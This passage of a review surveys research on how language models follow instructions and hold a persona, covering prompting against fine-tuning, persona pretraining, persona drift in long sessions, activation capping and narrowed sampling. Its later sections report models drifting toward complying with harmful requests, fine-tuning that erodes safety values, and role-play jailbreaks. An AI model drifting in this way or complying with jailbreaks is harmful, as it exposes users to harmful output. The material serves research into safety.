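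Hewitt and colleagues (2024) went further in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained base models on answers alone, without the requests, and the models still responded to requests. Models trained on a narrow task, such as writing poems, also carried out other kinds of request, such as giving a recipe. The researchers produced some of this effect by adjusting a base model's predictions with a few hand-written rules. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the text, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of a small set of words.

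These experiments are good evidence that the link between a request and its answer is already in the base model. How strongly they support the broader hypothesis depends on what counts as following an instruction. A grader may prefer a helpful answer that misses one of five conditions, so a high preference score doesn't show that a model can meet all five. Success on single requests also doesn't show that a model can handle a conversation.

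Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that prompting falls short in conversations. The table compares the MT-Bench scores, out of 10, of base models prompted with URIAL's three single-turn demonstrations and the developers' own instruct versions.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, instruct | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
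| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |

Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 did slightly better on first turns with the prompt than after the full training. On second turns, every model in the study did better after the full training.

The instruct models had far more training data than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on equal amounts of data. They took the same number of examples from the SkillMix collection and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score, which took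 only 20 to 30.

As the researchers added examples, second-turn scores rose with fine-tuning and fell with demonstrations in the prompt. All the SkillMix examples were single-turn, so neither method had shown the model a follow-up question. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model with the examples in its prompt copies their style too closely, while a fine-tuned model learns something more general. In another experiment, however, they found that two-turn demonstrations reversed part of the decline, so the gap between the methods partly reflects the choice of demonstrations.

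Poorer examples from the Evol-Instruct collection lowered the scores of both methods. Someone with 30 excellent examples and a single-turn task should therefore try them in the prompt first, and collecting thousands of mediocre ones for fine-tuning may waste effort. Running costs also matter with heavy use. URIAL's prompt is about 1,000 tokens, so a million requests add about a billion input tokens, though caching the processed prompt can reduce the cost. Fine-tuning costs money upfront but then allows short prompts.

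### Setting a character during pre-training

All these methods start with a finished base model and shape one of the characters it can already produce. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to create the desired character earlier. They wrote a constitution, a list of norms for an AI assistant, and had another language model write first-person comments on pre-training documents as that assistant. Each comment responded to the preceding text in the document and referred to relevant articles of the constitution. A special marker before each comment showed that the assistant was speaking.

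The comments were added to about 10% of the documents. Half of this text, by token count, was harmful and half was harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens each and together added 0.55% to the training text. The model learned to predict both the documents and the comments, so the assistant became another recurring speaker in the training data.

Minder and colleagues trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Two had no comments, and one of these also didn't learn from the harmful documents. The other three had the comments throughout pre-training, only in its last phase, or both. All five then had the same instruction tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations, with answers that expressed the same character's values. The researchers use the term "persona binding" for the connection between the assistant in these conversations and the character from pre-training.

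The models that had seen the comments from the beginning did best on multiple-choice questions about the constitution. In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, their rate of harmful choices was about 19 percentage points lower than that of models that saw comments only at the end. In smaller models, trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was about 4 points. One dilemma involves an AI that finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Comments in the last phase alone were enough for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

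One experiment shows that the assistant drew on its pre-training. Minder and colleagues removed from the instruction tuning every example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. The experiment tested citation, which is easier than acting on an article.

Writing the comments in the character's own voice also seems to matter. In the smaller models, using third-person comments or plain summaries of the documents gave little improvement on the constitution questions over using no comments.

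The method doesn't remove the need for instruction tuning. When the conversations used ordinary answers instead of ones that matched the character, most of the benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also weakened the values in all five models. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

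Minder and colleagues tested one kind of instruction tuning on small models and did not use reinforcement learning, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pre-training. They also tested only two sizes of model, so they can't establish how the advantage grows with scale. Their tests of values compared the probabilities of fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. These tests show which values the assistant favours, but not whether it keeps its character through a long conversation.

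### When the conversation contradicts the instruction

Instruct models still continue patterns, sometimes against an explicit instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests models on conversations where the pattern and the instruction conflict. In one test, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". A series of questions follows, each with the answer "EU" already filled in as if the assistant had given it. The model then answers one more question itself.

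One study tested 13 instruct models with between 1 and 50 inserted answers that contradicted the instruction. Five of the main tests asked for a fixed phrase, and eight asked for a task, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations. On average, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time for fixed phrases and 43% for tasks. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because half of the lengths tested had at least 11 contradictory answers in a row.

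With fixed phrases, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1%. Success was not clearly related to scores on standard ability tests. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, two of the paper's tables give 10% for fixed phrases, while another table and the text give 17%. The 10% figure is probably the right one for the main comparison, since the 13 models average 27% with it and 28% with the 17% figure. The paper consistently gives 57% for GPT-5.2 on tasks.

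An instruction seems to hold up better when the answers it calls for vary. In follow-up tests on three models, Camassa and Shiller asked for a one-word classification of each question, which requires reading it, and for a few sentences of random facts, which doesn't. The classification was about as fragile as the fixed phrases, while the random facts held up at least as well as the tasks. A model can easily copy an exact repetition, but a series of different sentences doesn't determine the next one. Requests for a single label are therefore most at risk from earlier mistakes in the conversation.

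Camassa and Shiller also tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its post-training. With one contrary answer in the conversation, it followed the instruction on tasks 30% of the time after instruction tuning and 94% after preference training with DPO. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the rate rose from 4% to 22%. A final stage of reinforcement learning, in which programs check the answers, brought no further improvement. In this model, preference training did the most to make an instruction outweigh the examples after it, but left the problem largely unsolved.

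Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. Hermes 4 70B went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks. Its written reasoning shows two different ways to fail. In one case, it worked out that it should write "USA" but then wrote "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, its reasoning was that the request for Russian was a mistake and the user must have meant French.

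The second decision isn't obviously wrong. A user who has seen dozens of French translations without objecting may well be happy with French, and a good human assistant might think so too. The experiment counts both cases as failures, so it probably overstates how often models get such conflicts wrong. The models' own preferences also affect which instructions they follow. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when instructed to write "I love being helpful" or that the earth is round, but only 6% of the time when instructed to write the opposite.

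When an instruct model answers in the wrong form, editing or regenerating the answer is therefore safer than leaving it in place and repeating the instruction. The same is true when the model slips out of character.

### Persona drift in instruct models

A character can also weaken without any planted examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other with different instructions, for example one to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and checked the reply with a short program. Within eight rounds, the model followed its own instructions noticeably less and began to follow the other speaker's.

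Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay is one reason models follow their opening instructions less well in long conversations. A language model gives each earlier token a weight when it computes the next one. The weights in each part of this calculation add up to 1, so the instructions share that total with more text as the conversation grows. If every token had the same weight, 100 tokens of instructions would get half of the total in a 200-token text and 5% in a 2,000-token one. Real weights are far from equal, but Li and colleagues found that the instructions' share did fall from turn to turn in a smaller Llama model. Raising that share made the instructions last longer, which supports attention decay as a cause but doesn't prove it.

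Li and colleagues studied characters assigned by a prompt. Two newer studies examine whether instruct models keep to their default character, the Assistant, and their findings about coding seem to conflict.

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations with three open models, 100 on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They tracked the models' activations along the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles. The activations stayed close to the Assistant when the models helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

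In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at several points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" In a fresh chat, a model may say it has no preferences, but after a coding session it may answer "Python". A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant style, and the researchers compared the scores with those after meaningless filler text of the same length. After one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler.

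Ding and colleagues found that the change appeared early and did not grow steadily. Compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, didn't reliably reverse it. Sections from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real coding work in general, not the history of one project. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 showed a large drop of 1.20 points, GPT-6 showed almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

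The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, their main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points. Five different judges disagreed on whether the average score rose or fell, and the combined scores of two of them showed no clear change.

Both studies could still be right, because they asked the models different kinds of questions. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous reply. A request to fix some code keeps a model in its usual role, so a conversation of such requests should show little drift. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal, which makes a change of character more likely to show. The coding session must also have had some effect, since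 the same questions got more guarded answers when they followed filler text instead.

The measurements differ too. A model can name a favourite language and remain a helpful assistant in every other way, so the judge could record a change where the activations barely move. Session length is a less likely explanation because the change appeared early. Measuring the activations while models answer Ding and colleagues' questions would be a direct test.

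Some drift is harmless, such as a model saying it likes Python. But Lu and colleagues found that the further a model had moved from the Assistant persona in one reply, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Ding and colleagues found a practical problem in four Claude models, which more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

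For people with access to the model's activations, Lu and colleagues offer a remedy called activation capping. It changes the activations h only when they have moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the Assistant, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies in that direction, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2v to h. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 6, h stays the same. In two models, capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using those same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

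A user who can only write text can insert a reminder. Ding and colleagues used one of about 78 tokens, which brought nearly all the models' scores close to the maximum. But the reminder said the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is more or less the answer that scored well on their questions. On new tests of output format, the reminder worked no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention a character, so reminders may help by drawing the model's attention back to instructions in general.

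### A cost of the training

Post-training narrows the range of a model's output, as the lower variation in self-reported traits suggested. This is useful when there is one right answer but harmful when the output should vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured this problem by asking models to choose options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The table gives the average distance across five tasks between the requested and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

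| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable samplers either, since all three did badly on the two most uneven five-option tasks. Another experiment kept the prompt the same and applied the weight changes from instruction tuning a little at a time. The distance rose as more of the change was applied, from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5. Only the weights changed, so the training must have caused the rise.

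The loss built up through post-training. In OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after the last stage of reinforcement learning. More training alone did not cause the loss. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 further on trillions of tokens that weren't instructions to make a coding model, and the coding model's distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

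This can make a simulated population look far too uniform. When GPT-4o answered survey questions as people with given demographic traits, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 runs. The combined answers of 100 such people had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once to estimate the whole distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22.

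That single estimate is better for finding out how opinions divide, but it doesn't give separate answers for individual people. For those, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between runs reduced the distance to 0.36. A base model could also work if the user can check its output for slips and discard the bad runs.
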